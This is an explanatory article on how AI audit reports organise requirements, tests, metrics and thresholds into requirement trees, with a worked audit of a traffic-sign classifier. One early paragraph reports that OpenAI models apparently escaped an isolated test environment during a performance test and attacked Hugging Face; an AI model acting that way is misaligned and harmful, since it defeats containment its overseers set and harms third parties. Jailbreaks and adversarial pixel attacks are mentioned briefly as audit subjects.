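# Audit reports for AI systems: arranging requirements, tests and metrics in a tree

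## What an audit report on an AI system contains

An audit of an AI system is a structured check of the system, or the organisation behind it, against criteria fixed beforehand. The auditor sets out the criteria, tests, results and conclusion in a report, which developers, customers or regulators use to decide whether the system is fit for purpose. Audits matter most where errors hurt people, as in medicine, hiring, policing and transport.

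A thorough audit produces dozens of results in different forms, such as a percentage, a delay in milliseconds, or a finding that a document is missing. A requirement tree is one way to organize them. It puts broad obligations at the top, narrower requirements below them, and individual tests at the bottom, so a reader can trace an obligation down to the measurements behind it. Software engineers have used similar structures since the 1970s, and AI auditors adopted them much later.

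### Audit, test, evaluation and certification

People use these words loosely, often for the same piece of work. In the narrow sense, a test is a single check with a recorded result. According to Das Informatik-Magazin's *Trial, Error, Trust* (2026), its usual purpose is to find out whether a system does what its developers built it for. The article's example shows how limited such a test can be. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models apparently broke out of an isolated test environment during a performance test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The author, Aleksandra Sowa, remarks ironically that the models exceeded expectations. An auditor checking them against a requirement to stay inside the test environment would have recorded a failure.

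An evaluation is a larger measuring procedure, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a red-teaming exercise (in which people try to provoke failures) or a study of how much a system helps its users with some task. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats an audit as a formalised process with evaluations like these underneath it. An audit also needs a baseline before it starts, because a benchmark score of 80 has no built-in pass mark. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) sorts audits by whether the baseline comes from technical specifications, legal requirements or voluntary ethical principles. These categories overlap in practice, since an auditor who checks compliance with a law usually needs technical measurements.

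An audit can also cover how people made the product. The engineers' association IEEE defines a software audit as an independent evaluation of whether products and processes conform to regulations, standards, plans and procedures. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) adopt this definition for AI in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They draw an analogy to a power plant that delivers electricity without interruption but pollutes the river, a problem that ordinary quality control would miss.

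Certification ends with a certificate, in which a recognised body attests that a system meets a named standard. Companies have long relied on certificates for technical products, but Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues in the Light*, found that standards organisations had not yet fully established a certification process for AI. They used an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to assess EmoPy, an open-source program that reads emotions from faces. The catalogue gave the work a clear structure but was cumbersome and slow to use. EmoPy no longer had a development team, so they had to rely on old documentation and some helpful replies from former developers. Because an abandoned program is harder to assess, the trial is better evidence that documentation matters than of how much work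 it takes to certify a commercial product. Not every system needs a certificate, and Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Certification of AI Systems* offers criteria for deciding when one is necessary, with the stated aim of avoiding overregulation.

The typical division of labour looks like this:

| | Who commissions it | Who performs it | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Development team | Engineers | The same engineers |
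| Evaluation | Developer or outside institute | Researchers inside or outside the company | Developers, customers, often the public |
| Internal audit | Company leadership | A dedicated team of employees | Leadership and product teams |
| External audit | Company, customer or authority | Independent third party | Board, executives, sometimes regulators; the public in a shortened version |
| Certification | Company that wants the certificate | Certification body | Customers and authorities |

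For some high-risk systems in the European Union, the outside assessor is a "notified body", an organisation that a member state designates to check whether systems comply with the law (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*).

Internal auditors can examine a model's training data and intermediate versions, while external auditors often see only its outputs. But internal auditors share an interest with the company they are checking, as Raji and colleagues concede. Verma and colleagues report that the public has little trust in internal audits, partly because companies rarely publish the results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want to give independent external auditors the access an insider has, including staff interviews and governance records, under strict confidentiality rules.

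### What goes into the report

Brundage and colleagues ask for a standard structure for audit reports, covering the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

The assurance level is how much confidence the auditor claims in a conclusion, given the evidence and access behind it. Two auditors can both write "no serious defects found", but one who has examined the model and questioned the staff can claim more confidence than one who has read only the company's own documents. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for the most capable AI systems. The first corresponds to the best current practice. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth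 is feasible yet.

An audit's scope is just as easy to get wrong. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), which describes pilot audits at two organisations, requires a principled risk assessment before auditors set the scope. Without one, the auditor may measure whatever is easiest.

Staufer and colleagues offer a more detailed list. They say a report should identify the auditors, the object of the evaluation and the method. It should also disclose the auditors' access and resources, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Under each heading, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The researchers graded 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, against this list, scoring each point 0 if it was missing, 1 if reported minimally and 2 if reported comprehensively. The average over all points was 0.86.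 Limitations scored highest, at 1.30, followed by the object of the evaluation at 1.25 and the method at 1.15. Access scored 0.35, and the selection and payment of the auditors scored 0.15.

Those last two figures are poor, partly because many of the 20 documents were developers' reports on their own models rather than commissioned independent audits. The grades also measure only disclosure, so a sloppy evaluation described frankly could outscore a careful one described less openly. Still, readers who don't know what the evaluators could see can't judge how much to trust a clean result.

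### Requirements, metrics, KPIs and verdicts

A requirement is a statement of what the system or its makers must achieve, specific enough for an auditor to judge whether it has been met. "The system should be trustworthy" is too vague. "The system finds pedestrians in heavy rain" is more specific, but an auditor still needs to know how to measure this and what result is good enough.

A metric is a quantity that a test measures, such as the share of pedestrians found in heavy rain. A key performance indicator, or KPI, combines a metric with two further parts: a threshold, which is the value the metric must reach or stay below, and an exposure, which is the duration or number of cases over which the tester measures it. This three-part definition follows Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, who use the plain word "indicator". Their example is an aircraft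 that taxis by itself, with a neural network estimating its position from optical sensors. The danger is that it leaves the side of the runway. One of their indicators reads:

*number of lateral runway overruns ≤ 1 in 1,000,000 taxi operations*

The metric is the number of overruns, the threshold is 1, and the exposure is a million taxi operations. Without the exposure, the indicator is meaningless, because one overrun in ten operations would satisfy it. A short exposure can also mislead, because an aircraft with a true overrun rate of one in a thousand operations has a better than one-in-three chance of completing a thousand without an overrun.

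Denney and Pai also derive an indicator for a single scenario, a slow taxi at dusk on a wet runway in poor visibility. If a tenth of all taxi operations happen in such conditions, they cut the exposure to 100,000 operations and leave the threshold at 1. But one overrun in those 100,000 operations uses up the entire allowance of one per million, so there could be no overruns in the other 900,000. A reader can notice this only if the report gives the exposure next to the threshold.

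The verdict is the result recorded for a test or a requirement: pass, fail, not tested or not applicable. The last two have their own labels because readers might take a blank to mean that all was well. In a metric-based test, the verdict depends on a measurement. In an evidence-based test, the auditor decides by examining documents, code or data, for example by checking whether written instructions for labelling images exist and cover the difficult cases.

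### From a flat list to a tree

Suppose an auditor tests a pedestrian detector for cars and lists the results in the order of testing: the percentage of pedestrians found, the delay in milliseconds, the number of false alarms per hour, and a note that the labelling instructions were complete. Nobody can add these results up or rank them. To judge whether finding 97 per cent of pedestrians is good enough, the reader needs a threshold, which somebody has to have chosen. Raji and colleagues raise this problem for fairness, asking how close to equal a system's performance must be across groups. They note that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and leave the equivalent for ethics to future work.

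A flat list also doesn't state what each result is for. The number of false alarms per hour might matter for passenger comfort or for the danger of sudden braking in traffic, and those could call for different thresholds. An overall average can be especially misleading. Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021) warn in *Towards Auditable AI Systems* that a system can do better than its predecessor on average but much worse for a subgroup, and they cite skin cancer detection for Black patients. An average therefore can't show whether a system meets an obligation to serve all patients.

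A requirement tree ties each result to its purpose. Here is a small invented one for the pedestrian detector, before any testing:

- The detector protects pedestrians on the roads for which its maker intends it.
  - It finds pedestrians in poor visibility.
    - Test: share of pedestrians found in heavy rain
    - Test: share of pedestrians found at night
  - It finds them early enough for the car to brake.
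    - Test: delay between a pedestrian's appearance in the camera image and the detection
  - Its makers control the quality of the training images.
    - Test: share of wrong labels in a random sample of images
    - Test: review of the written labelling instructions

Every line is a node. The line on poor visibility is the parent of the rain test and the night test, and a child of the node at the top. A node with no children is a leaf, and in this kind of tree each leaf is a single test. The first four leaves are metric-based and still need a threshold and an exposure before they become KPIs. The review of the labelling instructions is evidence-based.

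The thresholds, not the tree, make milliseconds comparable with percentages, by turning each measurement into a verdict. The tree links each result to a requirement, so a reader can see at once that a failure in the night test counts against the requirement on poor visibility. It also makes gaps easier to see. This tree has no leaf for snow, children or wheelchair users, and those omissions would be hard to spot in a list of forty results.

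### Where the idea comes from

This arrangement predates AI audits. In 1977 Jim McCall and colleagues at General Electric, working for the US Air Force, described software quality in three layers. The top layer was factors that matter to users and managers, such as reliability or maintainability. Each factor depended on criteria that programmers could recognise in the software, such as simplicity or consistency, and each criterion was measured by metrics. Because one criterion could support several factors, the scheme was strictly a network, though people usually draw it as a tree.

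In the 1980s Victor Basili and David Weiss added a method for choosing the metrics, which became known as goal-question-metric. The engineer first states a goal, then writes questions to check whether the project has reached it, and only then picks metrics to answer them. For the pedestrian detector, the goal might be to brake in time. The question might then be how late the slowest detections come, and the metric might be the delay that 99 per cent of detections stay under. This order helps engineers avoid collecting numbers just because they are easy to collect.

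Raji and colleagues cite a count of at least 63 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI by 2020, and complain that the industry lacked proven methods for putting them into practice. Their internal audit framework has five stages. The auditors settle the purpose and the relevant principles (scoping), chart the people and components involved (mapping), gather the documentation (artifact collection), probe the system (testing), and compare the results with the principles (reflection). They analyze possible failures to decide which tests to run first, and grade each risk as high, mid or low according to its likelihood and severity. A summary report collects the documents and analyses.

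The paper illustrates the path from principle to test with an invented photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The principle is fairness, and the feared failure is that the booth overlooks people who express themselves differently, such as some autistic people. The tests use inputs designed to provoke that failure. The example includes all the links between obligation and test, but doesn't arrange them in a formal tree. Both worked cases in the paper are hypothetical, so it offers a design for an audit but no evidence of how well the design performs. The paper describes the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

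German-speaking institutions started from product inspection. In October 2020 the BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, held a workshop with Fraunhofer and the association of the TÜV companies, which test vehicles for roadworthiness. In the resulting white paper, Berghoff and colleagues reported that there were no generally accepted standards, criteria or tools for auditing AI. They advised starting with a few safety-critical uses and generalising from there. For systems that existing standards did not fit, they recommended setting out claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two.

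In 2021, TÜV Austria and the University of Linz published *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a proposed catalogue in two parts, one stating the requirements and one instructing the auditor. They promised to make the requirements public, but four years later Autischer and colleagues found that the catalogue was still not public and turned to Fraunhofer's instead. Fraunhofer's catalogue groups its checks under six headings: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

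After a second workshop, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) presented a table that set the phases of an AI system's life against aspects such as security, robustness and traceability. It scored from 0 to 10 how well auditors could check each combination. The scores rate the available audit methods, not the quality of any particular system. They are rough, because they rest on the authors' intuition and on the best case among ten workshop talks. Traceability and risk management scored well because older audit methods carry over to them. The paper mentions in passing that the overlapping aspects could also be grouped in a "hierarchical tree-like structure". DIN's *German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence* (2022) updated the list of missing standards in December 2022, and the BSI has since worked on a catalogue of requirements with the car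 supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT. The basic question remained open in June 2026, when *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Juergens, 2026) reported that TÜV's AI Lab still had to work out how anyone can recognise an AI system that deserves trust.

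## How an obligation is broken down into testable requirements

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness. No test can show whether a level is appropriate, or whether a carmaker has met a duty not to endanger pedestrians. Somebody has to break such duties down, step by step, into statements about one particular system that an engineer can show to be true or false by running a test, or an auditor by reading a file. Each step involves a choice that the duty doesn't determine, so readers need to see who made it and why.

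### From a duty to a sentence that a test can decide

For the invented pedestrian detector, one path from the top of the tree to a single test might run like this:

1. Duty: The detector protects pedestrians on the roads for which its maker intends it.
2. Scope: Those roads are town streets in Germany, by day and night, in any weather except snow and thick fog.
3. Risk: In heavy rain the detector overlooks someone and the car doesn't brake.
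4. Objective: The camera misses so few people in rain that the car's radar can make up for it.
5. Criterion: In rain of at least 10 millimetres an hour, the detector finds at least 97 per cent of pedestrians within 40 metres.
6. Test: An engineer runs the detector on 5,000 pictures of pedestrians in such rain, none of them from the training data, and counts.

Setting the scope already limits what will be tested. Once the maker excludes snow, no test further down the tree will cover it, and something other than a test has to keep people from relying on the detector in a snowstorm.

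The objective is easy to skip because an engineer can write the criterion without it, but it gives the reason for requiring 97 per cent. Without an objective, 97 may just be the number the system happened to reach. If the radar catches nine in ten of the people the camera misses, a camera that misses 3 per cent leaves 3 people in 1,000 whom neither sensor sees, and the maker can argue about whether that is tolerable.

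Some legal duties can be broken down into yes-or-no questions. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) goes through that summary field by field, with five questions about the period in which web crawlers collected the data. Does the summary give a period? Does it give one for each crawler? Are the dates exact? Are they in the right format? Is all the information accurate? Anyone with the summary can answer all of these except the last, which requires the provider's own records. Some of the questions also depend on the first. If the summary gives no period, the questions about crawlers, dates and format can't be answered, and an auditor who marks them as failures counts one omission four times.

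A testable requirement can be weaker or stricter than the obligation it came from. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) turned road rules into short statements about driver-assistance functions and recorded which systems met them. One statement is that the function identifies most stop signs. This is weaker than the rule, because drivers have to obey all stop signs, and a function that misses four in ten could pass. Article 10 of the AI Act requires training data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". A test that fails a data set for one wrong label is stricter than the law, and hardly any large data set would pass it.

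### Fraunhofer's catalogue: damage first, thresholds later

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), the English edition of Fraunhofer's catalogue, gives the most detailed account of how to break down an obligation. It divides six dimensions into 19 risk areas, followed by levels for objectives, criteria and measures. Reliability, for example, has five risk areas: regular inputs, corrupted or manipulated inputs, inputs outside the system's intended domain, estimates of uncertainty, and changes over time. Five of the six dimensions have a risk area for changes over time, called "control of dynamics".

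The auditor begins by rating how much damage a malfunction could do in each dimension, and skips any dimension with a low rating. Fairness, for example, is a low concern for a system that predicts machine failures but a high one for a system that decides on loans. Reliability can never get a low rating because, as Poretschkin and colleagues remark, a system whose errors didn't matter could be replaced with one that produces random outputs.

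The auditor or developer then analyzes the risks in each remaining risk area, which depend on how the system is used. A program that suggests how to complete a handwritten word can make mistakes that would be unacceptable in one that verifies signatures on contracts. The auditor or developer uses the relevant risks to set objectives, which state when the remaining risk is acceptable, and then derives criteria for checking whether the objectives are met. A criterion is a metric with a target interval where possible, and a qualitative statement otherwise.

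In the fairness dimension, much of this breakdown happens before any measurement. The developer documents which groups the system might disadvantage, and then what counts as unfair in this application. For example, setting an insurance premium by age may be appropriate, but setting a car insurance premium by sex is undesirable. The developer also has to choose between group fairness, such as equal hit rates for all groups, and individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly. A system can satisfy one and violate the other, so the choice may determine whether the system is judged fair.

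Poretschkin and colleagues set no minimum values in their catalogue because a threshold that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends that standards set common requirements for backing up a robustness claim instead of a single test, metric or threshold. Those requirements might lead an auditor to test an image classifier on unfamiliar kinds of pictures and a language model on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Because of this flexibility, two auditors can follow the same catalogue but choose different thresholds and reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

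The catalogue's lowest level consists of measures, sorted by whether they apply to the data, the AI component, the surrounding system, or operation. A measure can be a test or a precaution, such as restricting how many queries a user may send. Each measure produces documentation, either a test report or a description of a process. Because it includes precautions, this level is broader than the bottom of a requirement tree, which consists of single tests.

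The auditor then works back up, starting with the risk areas. For each one, the auditor argues how far the measures meet the criteria and records any discrepancies, which don't automatically mean failure. For each dimension, the auditor then gathers the gaps and weighs the remaining risk against the damage rating. The final judgement covers all dimensions together because they can conflict. For instance, publishing more about how a system works can help attackers. A gap can be acceptable if it stays within reasonable limits and the developer can plausibly show that a trade-off makes it unavoidable.

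Other German schemes resemble this one. For example, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the voluntary MISSION KI standard for lower-risk systems also has six quality dimensions and an analysis of protection needs before any requirement is rated.

### Fifty requirements for cars

*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues) describes the catalogue by BSI, ZF and TÜViT, which takes its parent obligations from existing car standards and adapts them to neural networks. ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, recommends testing a system against worst-case errors, and this became Requirement 7. It also recommends comparing the finished system with the engineers' model of it. Because people can't read a neural network as they read ordinary code, this recommendation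 became Requirement 33, which calls for explanations of the network's decisions.

The 50 requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation, but not fairness or privacy. BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), the notice that accompanied the results, also limits the work to certain aspects of car systems.

The auditor chooses among the requirements using the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), defined in ISO 26262. It runs from A, the lowest risk, to D, the highest, and depends on how often people are exposed to a hazard, how well the driver can control it and how severe the injuries could be. For each level, the catalogue rates a requirement as highly recommended, recommended or not recommended. All three requirements printed in the paper are highly recommended at every level, so they don't show how many requirements the scheme would exclude.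 The German car industry's association, VDA, has since taken a similar approach to AI in quality management. In its *AI in QM Yellow Volume* (2026), the user determines a project's risk class before assessing the requirements.

Alagarswamy and colleagues also rate how much work each requirement causes:

| Requirement | Applicability to other uses | Effort to make it concrete | Testability | Decided by |
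|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7: performance within the allowed worst-case error | Complex | Major | High | Measurement |
| 30: independence of training, test and evaluation data | Simple | Minor | High | Evidence |
| 33: explanations of the model's decisions | Complex | Minor | Medium | Both |

Requirement 7 scores high on testability, but no one can test it as written because it is a template with two blanks, "performance" and "allowed worst-case error". For an assistant that recognises traffic signs, the researchers filled these with accuracy and a minimum of 90 per cent in heavy rain. If they had chosen a deliberate attack on the camera image as the worst case, the same requirement would have produced a different test. They present the 90 per cent as an illustration and say that domain experts would have to justify a real figure. Requirement 30 has no blanks, which helps explain why it is so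 easy to apply to different uses.

The catalogue also separates requirements on the whole system from requirements on the AI inside it. Requirement 7 is for the whole system, but in their trial audit the researchers applied it to a sign classifier alone, without the detector that must first find the sign in the picture. A good result for the classifier would not show that the whole system meets the requirement.

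A follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was to develop concrete test criteria by September 2024, according to B2B Cyber Security. BSI's undated overview *Automated driving as an AI application area* lists the preparatory project's results but no final report or report template from AIMobilityAudit. BSI calls the preparatory results a first step towards a technical guideline.

### QUAIDAL: ten criteria for training data

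In July 2025 BSI published QUAIDAL, a draft catalogue that deals only with training data. Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025) explains that it translates the AI Act's abstract requirements for data into building blocks, measures, and metrics and methods. The quality criteria above these form a fourth level. heise online's *Data quality* reports ten criteria at the top and 143 metrics and methods at the bottom. Because the 143 include methods, they can't all be counted as tests with a pass mark. Development teams choose the measures that suit their project.

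Two of the criteria are representativeness and diversity, which are easy to confuse. A set of photographs with equal numbers of people from every age group is diverse, but it doesn't represent a town where a third of the residents are over 65. For representativeness, heise online mentions recording as many relevant characteristics of the target population as possible, weighting subgroups deliberately and collecting enough data on rare combinations. Each of these steps leads to different metrics, so a report that contains only "representative: pass" omits most of the information.

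BSI also put the draft into two machine-readable repositories and invited outsiders to propose their own building blocks, measures and metrics. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project notice, describes prEN 18284, a forthcoming European standard on the same subject, which is to define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. If the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers, which is not the case for companies that follow QUAIDAL.

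### From the articles of the AI Act to 66 checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) groups the Act's obligations for high-risk systems, which are scattered over many articles, under 11 requirements. Seven are principles from an EU expert group's ethics guidelines, such as transparency and human oversight. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping, which the Act prescribes in more detail than the guidelines did. The paper divides the 11 requirements into 48 sub-requirements with 66 verification activities. Each activity has a reference, such as an ISO standard, an auditors' manual or a research paper, and a target (data, model, processes or final product).

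Each activity is also either a control, which checks processes, documents and safeguards, or a test of how the system behaves. There are 53 controls and only 13 tests, and several of the tests don't require the system to perform well. For stress testing, the assessor checks whether the system has been put under extreme loads, and for red teaming, whether adversarial testing takes place. A system that failed both would still satisfy the wording. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (2026) has the same weakness in its translation of the Act for transport, where the criterion for adversarial testing is that someone carries out and documents standardised tests.

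Buscemi and colleagues reasonably leave out thresholds, because their mapping covers every sector and can't contain one for each. They describe it as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and they allow for other decompositions depending on context, sector and risk. But someone still has to set the threshold for a given system. With the truck maker Scania, they applied the mapping to a system that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The stress-testing entry describes a concrete test, running baseline models under heavy simulated traffic, but still has no pass mark.

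The four catalogues divide up the work differently:

| | Starting point | Levels | How the auditor or team narrows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer | Possible damage | 6 dimensions, 19 risk areas, objectives, criteria, measures | Damage rating for each dimension |
| BSI, ZF and TÜViT | Existing car standards | 50 requirements, then parameters and a test for each use | ASIL |
| QUAIDAL | The AI Act's duties on data | 10 criteria, building blocks, measures, 143 metrics and methods | Choice of suitable measures |
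| AI Act mapping | The Act's duties for high-risk systems | 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements, 66 activities | Context, sector and risk |

The same name can refer to different levels in different catalogues. A "criterion" is near the bottom in Fraunhofer's catalogue, where it may contain a number, but at the top in QUAIDAL, where it is a single abstract word. Anyone matching two catalogues therefore has to compare what each item could be used to decide.

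### When one test serves several requirements

The AI Act mapping has separate log checks under human oversight, accountability and record-keeping. Their wording varies, but one well-kept log could satisfy all three. If the auditor draws the log check once and connects it to all three requirements, the result is a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree, because a node in a tree has at most one parent. Its lines all lead from broader items to narrower ones and never form a loop.

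Copying the check under each parent preserves the tree, but someone may later update one copy and forget the others, or a reader may count one good log as three successes. Poretschkin and colleagues avoid these problems by having developers document a measure in one risk area and cross-reference it from the others. The underlying records then form a graph, but the report can still show them as a tree, which is much easier to print and read.

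However, requirements that share evidence don't always share a verdict. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) examines qualities of data, such as accuracy and traceability, under both the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR requires a company to correct or erase wrong personal data, so even one wrong date of birth matters to the person concerned. The AI Act requires the data set as a whole to be good enough for its purpose. One inspection of the data can serve both laws, but because the conditions for passing differ, the safest arrangement is two leaves with separate verdicts that point to the same inspection.

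### Requirements that nobody can test

Some requirements are untestable only because they are vague, and clearer wording fixes that. Others lack a reliable test method. For Requirement 33, which was rated medium for testability, the researchers' trial used a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the network. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence* has since pointed to a 2025 white paper on such after-the-fact explanations, and BSI calls their secure and reliable use in assessments questionable. An auditor can still produce the highlighted images, but a "pass" based on them may be weak evidence that the system meets the requirement.

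Lack of access can also make a requirement hard to test. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that fully checking the quality of training data often takes more transparency than current policy requires of companies. A regulator might, for instance, have to inspect the source code that processed the data. Insiders can run such a test, but most other people can't.

In all these cases, the requirement should stay in the tree with the verdict "not tested" and a reason. Deleting it makes the parent look fully covered. Replacing it with something easier, such as a check that a document on explainability exists, is worse if the report doesn't mention the replacement.

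### Overlaps and gaps

Siblings in the tree overlap when the same defect counts against both. Fraunhofer's reliability dimension separates two of its risk areas by what the system is meant to handle. Corrupted inputs that it should still handle belong to robustness, and inputs it was never meant to handle belong to intercepting errors. Heavy rain is therefore a robustness problem if the maker allows driving in it. Otherwise, the system has to detect that it is outside the conditions it was built for. The boundary between dimensions is less clear. Robustness includes manipulated inputs, while safety and security covers the falsification of data that the system needs in operation, so an attack on a camera image could plausibly go under either. Such an overlap has little effect on any single verdict, but it can make the same weakness look like two separate ones.

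Gaps are more dangerous. A set of children covers its parent if no system could pass all the children and still fail the parent, and a reader can check this by trying to invent such a system. In the AI Act mapping, the sub-requirement "Accuracy & Uncertainty" has only one child, calibration, which is how well the system's stated confidence matches its success rate. A detector that is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated but too inaccurate to be safe for driving, so calibration alone doesn't cover the parent. The mapping does include evidence of performance under technical documentation, but a reader who looks only under accuracy won't find it.

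Coverage is easier to achieve if the author splits the parent requirement into cases that together include every possibility. For example, every input is either inside or outside the intended domain, and every input inside it is either regular or corrupted. A list of dangers, by contrast, may be incomplete. Poretschkin and colleagues acknowledge that their list of risks is not exhaustive and require developers and auditors to look for others. Even a tree without visible gaps does not prove that the system is safe.

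Conversely, if a reader can think of a system that fulfils the parent but fails a child, the child is stricter than the parent. This may be deliberate, since a strict test sometimes takes much less work than an exact one, but the auditor should then say so in the report.

### Checks for any decomposition

A reader needs no technical training for most of these checks:

- Follow one test up to its duty and one duty down to its tests. The labels should match all the way. In the Scania example, model cards (short standard descriptions of a model) have the number M4.4, but in the mapping itself they are M4.3, and the next two entries are off by one as well. With 66 items, that is how evidence ends up in the wrong place.
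- Look for branches that have disappeared. The Scania table has no entry for societal and environmental well-being, one of the 11 requirements. Perhaps it didn't apply, but then the table should have a line marked "not applicable" with the reason.
- Underline words such as "appropriate", "adequate", "sufficient" and "most". Each needs a definition further down.
- Imagine a terrible result and ask whether the test would record a failure. If it only asks whether somebody carried out a test, it wouldn't.
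- Ask where each threshold comes from and who chose it.
- Check whether the test examined the whole system or only a part of it.
- Try to invent a system that passes every child and fails the parent. If that takes less than a minute, the tree needs another branch.

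## What each test must record

A leaf marked "heavy rain: pass" gives the reader a result but no way to check it. To judge the verdict, or to repeat the test a year later, the reader needs nine pieces of information. For the rain test of the invented pedestrian detector, they might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Share of pedestrians found, out of all those that people marked in the pictures | Nobody knows whether false alarms count |
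| Threshold and its justification | At least 97 per cent, because the radar catches nine in ten of the rest | The developer can pick the number after seeing the result |
| Data and conditions | German town streets, at least 10 millimetres of rain an hour, drawn at random from a test fleet's recordings | Drizzle passes for heavy rain |
| Sample size | 5,000 pedestrians | A score from 50 cases looks as solid as one from 5,000 |
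| Uncertainty | 98.0 per cent found, 95 per cent interval from 97.6 to 98.4 | A lucky sample looks like a good system |
| System version | Detector 4.2 with its camera settings | The result may belong to a model that is no longer in use |
| Procedure | Test script, number of runs, name of the tester | Two testers get different scores and can't find out why |
| Evidence link | Stored copy of the pictures, outputs and log | Nobody can recount |
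| Verdict | Pass | Readers each apply their own rule |

Testers of very different systems need to record almost the same things. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts on what AI developers should report when they test whether a model could help someone misuse chemicals or germs. Their checklist includes the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. It also includes a comparison, usually with human performance, which would improve many audits of other systems too.

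### The audit of a traffic-sign classifier

The trial audit by BSI, ZF and TÜViT shows what such records look like. Alagarswamy and colleagues compared ten driving functions and chose the traffic-sign assistant, which shows the driver the current signs. It was less critical for safety than most of the others but simpler to test. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on a public collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and audited it against three of the 50 requirements in their catalogue.

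For each requirement, they chose any parameters it needed, such as a threshold, and explained why. They then described the procedure, compared the findings with the parameters, and recorded a pass or a fail.

For Requirement 7, on worst-case performance, the threshold was an accuracy of more than 90 per cent in heavy rain. The auditors used software to add rain to pictures that the network had not seen in training. The network classified about 79 per cent of 2,580 rainy pictures correctly, so it failed. The auditors then replaced the rain with projected gradient descent, a digital attack that calculates small changes to the pixels that together push the network towards a wrong answer. Accuracy was about 21 per cent, so the network failed again.

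For Requirement 30, on independent data sets, the auditors consulted the documentation, code and data. They found that the developers had split the data into three sets before training, and recorded a pass.

For Requirement 33, on explaining the network's decisions, the auditors required each decision to depend on the sign's figure, colour and/or shape. They made heat maps of 60 random pictures from each class, showing which parts most influenced the decision. These parts were in the centre of the pictures, where the signs were. The auditors set no numerical threshold and recorded a pass.

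Arranged as a tree, the audit looks like this:

- The traffic-sign classifier meets the three selected requirements.
  - Requirement 7: its performance stays within the allowed worst-case error.
    - Test: accuracy in simulated heavy rain. About 79 per cent of 2,580 pictures, threshold above 90 per cent. **Fail**
    - Test: accuracy under a digital attack. About 21 per cent, threshold above 90 per cent. **Fail**
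  - Requirement 30: the training, test and evaluation data are independent.
    - Test: review of documentation, code and data. **Pass**
  - Requirement 33: explanations of its decisions are available and match the intended design.
    - Test: heat maps of 60 pictures per class, no numerical threshold. **Pass**

The two failures are better supported than the two passes, because another team could try to reproduce the 79 per cent figure but would find it harder to reproduce the auditors' impression of a heat map.

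### Where a threshold comes from

The auditors justified the 90 per cent threshold by saying that heavy rain is common in Germany and that an assistance system with this accuracy is still reliable enough. In effect, they only asserted that the threshold is right. That is enough for an illustration, but a real audit must argue for its threshold, starting from what happens after a wrong answer.

Suppose a driver passes 1,000 signs a year in heavy rain, overlooks one in 20 and relies on the display for those. At 90 per cent accuracy, the display is wrong 100 times a year, and about five of those times the driver has missed the sign too. At 99 per cent, this happens about once every two years. The real figures would probably be worse, because rain that hides a sign from the camera tends to hide it from the driver as well. Readers can judge whether five times a year is acceptable, which they could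 not do from the accuracy figure alone. The answer would change if the car adjusted its own speed to the signs.

The argument can also show that the metric is wrong. Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, so misreading a 30 km/h speed limit as 80 counts the same as misreading 100 as 120. A threshold for dangerous mistakes alone might be more useful than a stricter accuracy threshold.

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue that every threshold should come from a risk analysis of this kind. Conventional risk management takes the likelihood of a failure as given. For a trained model, they argue, the developers should instead decide how likely each harmful failure is allowed to be, then train and test the model against that limit.

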